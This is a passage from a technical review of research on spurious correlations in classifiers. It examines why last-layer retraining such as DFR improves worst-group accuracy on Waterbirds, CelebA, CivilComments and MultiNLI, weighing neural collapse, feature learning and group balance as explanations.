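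The average margin includes misclassified examples, whose margins are negative, so it partly measures held-out accuracy, which should correlate with test accuracy in the same group. This may explain the high coefficients on MultiNLI, though Hill and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The average margin did not always predict accuracy better than the minimum. On Waterbirds its correlation with accuracy was negative for both majority groups, and on CivilComments it was only slightly more predictive. The journal version doesn't report the average margin.

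Even perfect measurements would not have tested claim 5 properly, because a group's minimum margin on the data used for fitting doesn't show whether the classifier works on other images from that group. In the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin classifier gives all four groups a minimum margin of 1 and classifies new images correctly. In the example with the unusual bird, the majority and minority groups again have the same minimum margin, but the classifier fails on hard minority images.

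### The accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier itself

Hill and colleagues could have tested this directly with little extra work, because they had already fitted an SVM to the held-out features for their convergence test. Neither version of their paper reports the SVM's accuracy on the test groups. The linear layers that Chaudhuri and colleagues trained can't replace this test, because Adam can converge to a different classifier and some of the data were probably not separable.

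Waterbirds would suit this test best because its held-out set should be separable. Researchers could fit a hard-margin SVM to several subsets of equal size but different group ratios, then compare worst-group accuracy. The results on geometric skew and memorization suggest that worst-group accuracy would fall as the minority groups became smaller. If the SVM did well only when trained on balanced subsets, its robustness would depend on the balance of the data and not on the maximum margin alone.

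## What the network's features must contain

A new last layer can only reweight the features the network already produces. If those features held no information about the bird, neither a wider margin nor better-balanced data could help the classifier recognize waterbirds on land. Hill and colleagues accept the premise behind DFR that ERM has already learned the core feature. This premise holds on the standard benchmarks, partly because of pretraining, but it can fail elsewhere.

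### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the premise on Waterbirds. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the training set, which varied in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain gray. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the gray-background images, the groups differ only in the type of bird.

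| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was never trained on a bird against the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the worst group. But on gray backgrounds it did almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds, so it had learned to recognize the birds. Results were similar when the background was the label and the bird was the misleading cue. A network trained with a 95% correlation between the two reached 77.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 93.1% with the bird removed.

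The network in the bottom row was trained only on gray images, so it had no background correlation to learn, but it still reached only 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore lower accuracy too, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure only reliance on a spurious correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a landbird adds 2 to the landbird score and a water background subtracts 3, the network gets the image wrong, but it would get it right with no background or with half the weight on the background. Retraining the last layer can reduce that weight if the bird and the background affect different features.

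### Decoding the core feature

Removing a cue is an imperfect test, because the blank area may itself resemble one of the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tried to decode the core feature by fitting a logistic regression to the network's features on group-balanced data and measuring its worst-group accuracy on test images. They used Dominoes, a set of artificial images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half, which determines the label and is harder to learn, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The networks were ResNet-20s without pretraining.

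When the top half always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. Decoding still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the top half matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, decoding accuracy on all three versions was close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

A control experiment weakens the result at 100% correlation. The bottom half could be decoded from the features of a network trained only on the top digits, with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. At 100% correlation, the networks trained on both halves clearly beat this control only on digits, with 99%. Features that separate a 0 from a 1 evidently also help to separate a coat from a dress, so successful decoding doesn't prove that ERM learned the core feature. Below 100% correlation, however,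 decoding beat the control on every version.

Very strong correlations still lower accuracy after retraining. In another test, the label was the digit and the spurious feature was its color. At 95% correlation, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without any correlation. At 99.5%, it raised accuracy from zero to 80.4%, 14 points below that network.

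### Pretraining and specialized training

The network had learned much of the core feature before training on any Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to features from three kinds of ResNet-50 and got the following worst-group accuracies.

| Features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the benchmark | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
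| Trained on the benchmark from scratch | 53.9 | 85.0 |

Waterbirds has too few images to learn good features from scratch, whereas CelebA has enough. The network in the middle row never trained on Waterbirds, so its features for the Waterbirds training images could not have undergone neural collapse in the way the hypothesis requires. A new last layer on those features still beat the ordinary ERM classifier by 14 points.

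Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that training on the benchmark mattered even less for ConvNeXt, a newer image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. DFR reached 94.0% on Waterbirds without training the features on the benchmark and 94.3% with it. The pretraining images include many of the same kinds of birds, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. On CelebA, benchmark training raised the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%.

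Training methods designed for robustness seem to work mainly by finding a better last layer, rather than by learning better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, group distributionally robust optimization scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8% before DFR, but after DFR they scored 90.0% and 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialized method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after DFR.

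The choice of base network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 196 networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of satellite images, and those with higher average accuracy after ERM generally had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. Chest X-rays were the exception, and retraining often brought no improvement there.

### Why successful retraining rules out full collapse on new data

DFR raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 74.9% to 92.9%, which would be impossible if the features of every new image lay at exactly one of two points, one for each class. The last layer could then distinguish images only by the point at which they lay. The 25.1% of waterbirds on land that ERM misclassifies would lie at the landbird point, together with nearly all the landbirds, so a new last layer could correct those errors only by misclassifying the landbirds.

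Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the background from Waterbirds features, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. This is further evidence that the features had not collapsed to two points. Two points could separate the birds or the backgrounds, but not both, because landbirds on water would have to lie at the landbird point for one task and the water point for the other. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to decode during training in many networks, as partial collapse would cause.

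This reasoning rules out only exact collapse. If all the distances within a class shrank a hundredfold, a last layer with weights a hundred times as large could make the same distinctions. DFR makes this easier by rescaling each feature to unit variance. High decoding accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far the features have contracted.

We also can't infer from the success of retraining whether the training features collapsed. Retraining uses new images for both fitting and testing, so it could succeed even if the features of every training image lay exactly at their class mean, as the neural collapse hypothesis requires. Evidence about the training features has to come from the training images.

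Results on weight decay fit the hypothesis less well. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the decay settings before retraining, about five points below the best, and the highest after DFR. Zhao and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, so removing it should have reduced the ERM classifier's bias if collapse were the main cause. The test is indirect because Izmailov and colleagues did not measure NC1, and Kirichenko and colleagues' weight decay result on Waterbirds favors the hypothesis.

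### How a simple cue delays a complex one

In Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, the difficulty of each cue is under the experimenters' control. Each input is a string of $n$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is the product of $c$ of them and determines the label. The spurious feature is the product of $s$ others and agrees with the label with probability $\lambda$. Products of more numbers are harder to learn. At the start of training, the gradient toward the spurious inputs exceeds the gradient toward the core inputs by a factor of roughly

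$$(2\lambda - 1)\, n^{(c-s)/2}$$

if we ignore constants. With $c = 10$ and $s = 4$, this grows like $n^3$, so the network learns the spurious feature first.

That slows down the learning of the core feature. Once the network has made the best use of the spurious feature, it gives the correct label a probability of $\lambda$ on majority examples and $1-\lambda$ on minority examples. The gradient from each example is proportional to the remaining error, so on average it is proportional to

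$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without the spurious feature the error would be $1/2$, so the spurious feature multiplies the gradient toward the core feature by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is 0.19 at 95% correlation, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%, which fits the Dominoes results well. Qiu and colleagues found that at 99% correlation, networks given unlimited new examples still learned the core feature perfectly eventually. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance.

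A network can learn the core and spurious features at the same time, as it did when Qiu and colleagues used functions in which simple parts help the network learn harder ones. Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, in which the spurious feature dominates early training, therefore doesn't describe every dataset. Qiu and colleagues also showed that methods that use an early version of the network to pick out minority examples can fail when the features develop together.

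At high spurious correlations, the networks learned the core feature but also kept the spurious one, in a largely separate group of neurons, even with a penalty on the weights. Retraining then improved robustness by reducing the weights on the spurious group. These networks saw new examples at every step, so training data and new data followed the same distribution. Their features still encoded the spurious cue within each class, which means they had not collapsed. But most of the experiments used two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, which are a poor guide to whether a ResNet-50 collapses.

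### Noise in the core feature

A complex core feature is slow to learn, but a noisy one may never get enough weight. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyzed a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$, and at test time only the noise is left. The training loss is lowest when the core feature has a share $\alpha$ of the weight and the spurious feature has the rest, where

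$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

Suppose that the network passes a single feature to the last layer, mixed in these proportions. To recover the full core signal, the new last layer has to multiply that feature by $1/\alpha$. This also multiplies the spurious noise, leaving it with a weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. If the core signal is strong, the test error is then

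$$1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}$$

times the lowest possible error. If the standard deviation of the core noise is half that of the spurious noise, the factor is 1.25. If it is twice as large, the factor is 5.

Ye and colleagues proved that the same expression is an upper bound on the error of wider networks when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, apart from a term that vanishes with training time. When the core feature is noisier, they proved a lower bound on the error that can grow similarly. They saw the same reversal on Dominoes images with an ImageNet-pretrained network. ERM improved accuracy after retraining if the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and otherwise left the features worse than before. Freezing some features before ERM raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points when the noise was large.

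Ye and colleagues put the core noise of Waterbirds at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, which makes the dataset a favorable case for retraining. The true core noise is slightly higher because some birds are mislabeled.

### Features that mix the two cues

Even when the features contain the core cue, a linear layer may be unable to separate it from the spurious one. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a colored patch attached to the skin, while none of the malignant images do. To create the missing group for retraining and testing, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

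| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain in accuracy on the group that did worst under ERM. After retraining, a different group does worst, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rises by only 13 points.

ERM was about equally accurate on malignant images with and without patches, so the pasted patches can't have caused many of its errors on them. The rarity of malignant images, which make up 12% of the training set, may be a better explanation. After retraining, accuracy is higher on images with patches in both classes, by 13 points for malignant images and 18 for benign ones. A classifier that ignored patches should show no such difference. Perhaps the new layer learned to distinguish pasted patches from real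 ones, and so picked up a new spurious feature from the retraining data, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, which removed neurons that responded mainly to patches. Some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A last layer can change the weight of such a neuron but can't separate its two responses. They caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset don't generalize.

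*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces this kind of mixing to pooling. If a neuron responds to the lesion in one part of the image and to the patch in another, averaging over positions combines both responses before they reach the last layer. Its method replaces the plain average with a learned one that can give more weight to the positions showing the core feature. This outperformed DFR on every dataset tested, which suggests that some of the information DFR needs is present earlier in the network but no longer separable in the last layer's input.

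## Group balance in the retraining data as the rival explanation

After rejecting neural collapse and implicit bias, Hill and colleagues proposed that last-layer retraining helps mainly when the held-out data have better group balance than the training data. This explanation fits DFR, which balances the groups. It fits the "free lunch" experiments less well, because both training stages had the same group proportions. The researchers attribute those results largely to a second cause, a weak baseline.

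### How balance alone can change a classifier

Hill and colleagues leave open how better balance shifts weight from the spurious feature to the core feature. A simple example shows one way this can happen. The core feature is $+1$ for landbirds and $-1$ for waterbirds, and the background feature is $+1$ for land and $-1$ for water. Both have independent Gaussian noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classes are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of examples.

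Now fit a linear classifier by least squares to a very large sample. In this example, each feature gets a weight proportional to its average among landbirds divided by its variance within a class. The bird has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The background has an average of only 0.9, because 5% of landbirds are on water, and those mismatches add 0.19 to its variance. The weights are therefore proportional to

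$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{0.25} = 4, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{0.9}{0.25 + 0.19} \approx 2.05$$

A landbird on land scores $4 + 2.05 = 6.05$ on average, and a landbird on water scores $4 - 2.05 = 1.95$. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 2.25, so the classifier gets 99.6% of majority examples right but only 81% of minority examples.

If the groups are equal in size, the background averages zero in both classes, so it gets no weight. The direction becomes $(4, 0)$, and accuracy is 97.7% in every group.

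Neural collapse plays no part here, because training examples and new examples follow the same distribution. The maximum margin plays no part either, because the noise makes the classes overlap and no hyperplane separates them. The background weight isn't an error by the standard of ERM, since it raises average accuracy from 97.7% to 98.7% on data with the original proportions. Removing it therefore lowers average accuracy slightly, as DFR does.

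The table shows the same calculation for the group ratios in Hill and colleagues' main experiment. A 95% match corresponds to a ratio of about 0.053.

| Group ratio | Background weight, if the bird's weight is 4 | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 99.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

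Most of the gain comes from the first few minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of worst-group data in the retraining set. On average over the four benchmarks, the first quarter of that data gave 67% of the total gain over ordinary ERM, although part of that 67% came from class balancing.

The classifier in the example depends only on the group ratio, so refitting it on new data helps if the ratio is higher, hurts if it is lower, and changes nothing if it is the same.

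### The group-ratio experiment

Hill and colleagues tested for this pattern. They set the group ratios of the ERM training set and the held-out set independently to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, which gives 25 combinations per benchmark. To reach each ratio, they removed examples within each class, keeping the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

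The baseline was trained with ERM on the combined data from both stages, so retraining had no advantage in the amount of data. On Waterbirds, for example, the retrained model used 80% of the data for ERM and the other 20% for retraining, while the baseline used all of it for ERM.

Retraining was significantly better than ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it was worse when the held-out ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a network trained with ERM at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. A Swin-Tiny showed the same pattern on the two image benchmarks. Average accuracy hardly changed with the ratio, as in the example, where balance mainly affects which examples the classifier gets wrong.

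This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing methods, because the researchers changed the ratio themselves and held other things fixed. But if the total number of examples is the same at every ratio, the size of the smallest group limits that total, which leaves very little data on some benchmarks. The held-out fifth of the Waterbirds training set has about 11 waterbirds on land, so the equal-group setting can contain only about 44 images. At a ratio of 0.05, the same total leaves about one minority image per class. The limit is about 360 images on CelebA and about 4,200 comments on CivilComments, so the CivilComments results should be the least noisy.

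### What the correlations show

Hill and colleagues summarize the experiment with correlation coefficients between worst-group accuracy after ERM and worst-group accuracy after retraining.

| Held-out group ratio | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.793 | 0.929 | 0.348 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.74 |
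| CivilComments | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.80 |

Each coefficient is apparently calculated from five pairs of accuracies. With only five pairs, the coefficient for two unrelated, normally distributed quantities has an absolute value above 0.88 about 5% of the time. All the coefficients for Waterbirds and CivilComments exceed that threshold, but only one for CelebA does and none for MultiNLI do.

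The usual 95% interval for the weak CelebA coefficient of 0.348 runs from $-0.77$ to $0.94$. A single odd result can produce a coefficient this low. If four pairs lie exactly on a rising line and the retraining accuracy in the fifth drops back to the lowest of the other four, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.24. The low CelebA value is therefore poor evidence against the explanation, though the values around 0.8 are not much evidence for it either.

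A high coefficient also doesn't show that retraining helps. If retraining always lowered accuracy by ten points, the coefficient would still be 1. Any two quantities that improve steadily with balance will correlate. In the two-feature example, the five minority accuracies have a correlation of 0.94 with the numbers 1 to 5.

It is also unclear what varies within each column, though the columns are labeled by held-out ratio, which suggests that the training ratio varies. If so, a coefficient near 1 means that networks trained on better-balanced data stay ahead after retraining on the same kind of held-out set. If the held-out ratio alone determined the final accuracy, the coefficients would be close to zero. On this reading, the high values show that the first stage still matters, perhaps because balanced training gives better features.

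The workshop paper gives one coefficient per benchmark and appears to pair ERM and retraining at the same ratio, which is closer to the claim. In that paper, Hill and colleagues reported coefficients above 0.99 on both CelebA and CivilComments and wrote that the change in balance "almost completely determined" performance. In the journal version, they wrote that the two "correlate strongly". The best evidence in either version is whether the retrained classifiers perform above or below the ERM baseline, which the coefficients don't measure.

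### Balance without a spurious correlation

The way Hill and colleagues define minority groups may explain why CelebA and MultiNLI have the weaker coefficients. They list men as the minority in both CelebA classes, and sentence pairs with a negation as the minority in all three MultiNLI classes. If they applied the same ratio within each class, men would be equally rare among blond and non-blond people, and negations would be equally rare in all three MultiNLI classes. Gender and negation would then carry no information about the label, whatever the ratio.

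The groups are imbalanced in the original datasets. In the MultiNLI training set, 16% of contradictions contain a negation, compared with 2% of entailments and 3% of neutral pairs. In CelebA, 48% of the non-blond people are men, compared with 6% of the blond people.

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the two benchmarks with average coefficients above 0.9, the minority groups differ by class, so a lower ratio strengthens the spurious correlation. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the experiment may instead have tested how well a classifier works on a rare kind of input. More blond men in the data could help because blond hair looks somewhat different on men, but this isn't the mechanism in the two-feature example, where a background unrelated to the label gets no weight at any ratio.

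This may also explain why worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute the drop to the best balance for MultiNLI over-representing the majority groups, as Qiao and co-authors reported in 2025. But in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on the original MultiNLI proportions, group-balanced retraining reached 70.8%, six points more than retraining without group balance. The two results are compatible if equal groups help by removing a correlation that was already missing in the group-ratio experiment. There, further balancing would only replace ordinary sentence pairs with rarer ones.

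### What class balancing does to the groups

Most of the disputed results involve class balancing, which needs no group labels. Hill and colleagues compare three ways of doing it:

- *Subsetting* discards examples at random until all classes are as small as the smallest one.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the data but draws each class equally often.
- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

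They argue that all three also balance the groups to some extent, since groups are subdivisions of classes. But all three leave the group ratio within each class unchanged and alter only the overall distance from equal groups, which the journal version uses to define better balance.

We can measure this distance by the share of examples that would have to change groups to make all groups equal in size. The next table gives this share for each validation set before and after class balancing. It also gives the worst-group accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues got by retraining on half of each validation set. All three retrained classifiers used features from class-balanced ERM.

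| Benchmark | Share to move, before | Share to move, after | Retrained, no balancing | Retrained, class-balanced | Retrained, group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 28% | 0% | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 35% | 22% | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 39% | 10% | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 43% | 43% | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

The results broadly support group balance as the explanation. Class balancing helps on the three benchmarks where it brings the groups closer to equal size, and has no effect on MultiNLI, where it does not change the group sizes. It also performs about as well as group balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it leaves little group imbalance. The sizes of the gains fit less well, since CelebA has the largest gain but a smaller change in balance than Waterbirds or CivilComments.

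Class balancing can also help when there is no spurious feature, because it moves the decision boundary. Suppose the only feature is the core one, with class averages of $\pm 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 1, and one class makes up 15% of the data, as blond people do in CelebA. The classifier with the best average accuracy puts its boundary at 0.87, close to the rare class's average, and correctly classifies 55% of the rare class and 97% of the common one. Balancing the classes moves the boundary to zero, and both accuracies become 84%.

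The worst groups on CelebA and CivilComments both belong to the rare class, so a shift toward predicting that class would raise worst-group accuracy even if the classifier relied on gender or identity words as much as before. This shift may account for most of the effect on CivilComments. When LaBonte and colleagues kept the classes balanced but replaced nearly all the worst-group comments, accuracy barely changed. They concluded that part of DFR's gain comes from class balance alone. Calling this "implicit group balancing" makes the rival explanation harder to refute, because almost any change that favors the rare class then counts as support.

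### The "free lunch" re-examined

Hill and colleagues give different reasons for different parts of the earlier results. They attribute the CelebA and CivilComments results to the baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced classes by upsampling in both stages, which can harm ERM on these two benchmarks. In the newer experiments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling or upweighting fell sharply during training. Zhang attributes this to the network overfitting the minority group of the rare class because it trains on the same few examples repeatedly. On CelebA, upsampling draws each blond image almost six times as often as each non-blond one.

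Figures LaBonte and colleagues had already published support this criticism. Their comparison of methods includes class-balanced ERM from earlier work that used *early stopping*, which ends training when validation accuracy peaks.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no early stopping | 67.2 | 61.4 |
| Class-balanced ERM, early stopping | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Class-balanced retraining | 73.7 | 80.4 |

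With early stopping, retraining's 19-point advantage on CivilComments shrinks to 1.5 points. On CelebA the advantage disappears, although the early-stopping figure there has a standard deviation of almost eight points. This comparison isn't entirely fair to retraining, because early stopping used group labels to decide when to stop and class-balanced retraining used none.

A weak baseline explains why retraining looked so good, but that explanation is separate from group balance. The held-out set in the "free lunch" experiments was no better balanced than the training set, yet retraining greatly raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues attribute the damage to the dynamics of ERM, not to the class distribution. They suggest that retraining avoids it because fitting a linear layer to fixed features is more stable. Stability can't be the whole reason, because refitting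 the layer on examples the model had already trained on gained almost nothing.

For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point to the evenly split backgrounds in the validation data that LaBonte and colleagues used for retraining. This explains the rise from 81.9% for class-balanced ERM, which also had access to that data, to 92.6% after retraining. It doesn't apply to the experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues retrained on part of the Waterbirds *training* set, but it is doubtful that retraining helped there.

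### Automatic feature reweighting

*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and co-authors proposed in 2023, also improves robustness without group labels for the retraining data. The held-out set has the same distribution as the training set, but the loss counts some examples more than others. Hill and colleagues give the weight of example $i$ as

$$\omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j} \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

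Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the ERM network assigns to the correct label, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The setting $\gamma \ge 0$ controls how strongly the method favors examples the network gets wrong. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR is class-balanced retraining with upweighting.

Suppose 95% of the landbirds are on land, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each landbird on land and 0.20 for each landbird on water. A landbird on water then gets $e^{0.75\gamma}$ times as much weight as one on land. With $\gamma = 4$ this factor is about 20, which almost exactly offsets the 19-to-1 difference in numbers, even though AFR doesn't use group labels to compute the weights. With $\gamma = 2$ the landbirds on water have only 0.24 times the total weight of those on land, and with $\gamma = 8$ they have about 21 times as much.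 AFR therefore depends on a good choice of $\gamma$, and LaBonte and colleagues note that tuning such a setting requires group labels on the validation set.

The method also needs data the network was not trained on. After long training, a network can assign nearly full probability to the correct label of every training image, including the minority ones, and the method would then give all images in a class about the same weight.

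High loss is an imperfect sign of group membership. If a landbird on land is mislabeled and the model gives its recorded label a probability of 0.01, then with $\gamma = 4$ it would have about 43 times the weight of an ordinary landbird on land and more than twice the weight of a landbird on water. Hill and colleagues infer from the formula that AFR balances the groups, but they don't report how much total weight each group receives.

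### The class-balancing grid

To see whether their conclusion holds at the benchmarks' ordinary proportions, Hill and colleagues trained networks by ERM with each of four options: no balancing, subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. They then retrained each network's last layer with all four options. They trained the baseline networks on all the data, including the part otherwise held out for retraining.

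Without class balancing in either stage, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on all four benchmarks. On MultiNLI, ERM did better than every version of retraining. These results support the group-balance explanation because the experiments removed both the better-balanced held-out data and the damage from upsampling.

With class balancing, retraining usually did about as well as the best class-balanced ERM model, even when it started from a badly damaged network. The damage must therefore be largely in the last layer. Three combinations beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation.

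| Benchmark | Balancing during ERM | Balancing during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsetting | Upweighting |
| CivilComments | Upsampling | Subsetting |
| CivilComments | Upweighting | Upsampling |

Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter in these cases. These exceptions could also be due to chance. With three runs per setting and equal spread, a gap of one standard deviation is only about 1.2 standard errors, and each benchmark has 16 combinations in which one could appear. The exceptions are too weak to show that retraining has an advantage of its own, but they don't rule out a small one.

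Retraining the last layer may still have a practical advantage, because it reduces the harm from choosing a bad class-balancing method during ERM. The best method varies by benchmark, and an engineer without group labels can't easily tell which it is. Subsetting works best on CelebA, but on Waterbirds it removes about 70% of the landbirds and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### Equal groups with unequal results

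In full training, group balance is not all that matters, because different ways of balancing the groups don't work equally well. Upsampling, upweighting and subsetting can all give every group the same influence on average. Yet Hill and colleagues found that ERM with group-balanced upsampling or upweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, while group-balanced subsetting did not. Upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI.

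The differences are smaller for the last layer alone, but they don't always disappear. Hill and colleagues found that DFR with subsetting consistently beat DFR with upsampling or upweighting on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues found that subsetting had only a one-point advantage on CelebA, and that sampling did better by two or three points on CivilComments and MultiNLI.

Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to classify. Zhang describes a *spectral imbalance*, in which the features of minority groups usually vary more along their main direction than those of majority groups in the same class. In one CivilComments minority group, that variance is over 1.5 times as large as in the corresponding majority group. If minority examples in the two-feature example have 1.5 times the noise variance, retraining on equal groups still gives the direction $(4,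 0)$, but accuracy is 94.9% for the minority groups and 97.7% for the majority groups. Giving the background a slightly negative weight, as in $(4, -0.40)$, makes both 96.3%. Retraining would give that direction only if the minority groups had more total weight than the majority groups.

The best ratio can therefore be above 1, and Qiao and co-authors report that it is below 1 on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that equal groups may not give the highest worst-group accuracy, but they cite the same paper as evidence that equal groups often come close.

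*Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues introduced along with the "free lunch", provides a further test. SELF chooses at most 500 held-out examples and adjusts the existing last layer on them, with class balancing. One version chooses the examples with the highest loss, another chooses those on which the final network disagrees most with an earlier version of itself, and a control chooses at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

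| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Random selection | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest loss | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Most disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| All held-out data, group-balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Selecting by loss raised the share of worst-group examples, but on CivilComments accuracy was 18 points lower than with random selection. The selected comments were apparently too hard or too noisy to learn from, since the adjusted classifier got only 0.4% of them right. Better balance is therefore not enough if it comes from the wrong examples. AFR shares this weakness to some degree because it also favors high-loss examples.

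Random selection leaves the group proportions unchanged on average, but on CelebA it did 6.5 points better than retraining on all the held-out data. The standard deviation over three runs was 6.4 points, so this difference could be chance. LaBonte and colleagues also used group labels to tune the number of examples and the learning rate for SELF, which gives SELF an advantage over ordinary class-balanced retraining. Still, they took the SELF results as a sign that group balance doesn't fully explain why retraining works.

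### Independent evidence

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one research group, which has revised its own earlier claim. Zhang's thesis of December 2025 also concludes that better group balance is the main reason retraining works, but it draws on the same experiments, so it isn't a replication. The thesis also repeats the workshop paper's correlation of above 0.99 on CelebA, whereas the journal version reports values from 0.35 to 0.93.

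As of October 2026, no other team seems to have repeated the group-ratio experiment or published a direct challenge to it. A useful replication would set different ratios in the two CelebA classes, so that gender predicted hair color to a controlled degree. It would also report the accuracies as numbers, since Hill and colleagues show them only in plots. The "free lunch" result still needs a comparison between retraining on a random part of the training set and ERM with subsetting or early stopping on the entire set, with enough runs to detect a difference of two or three points.
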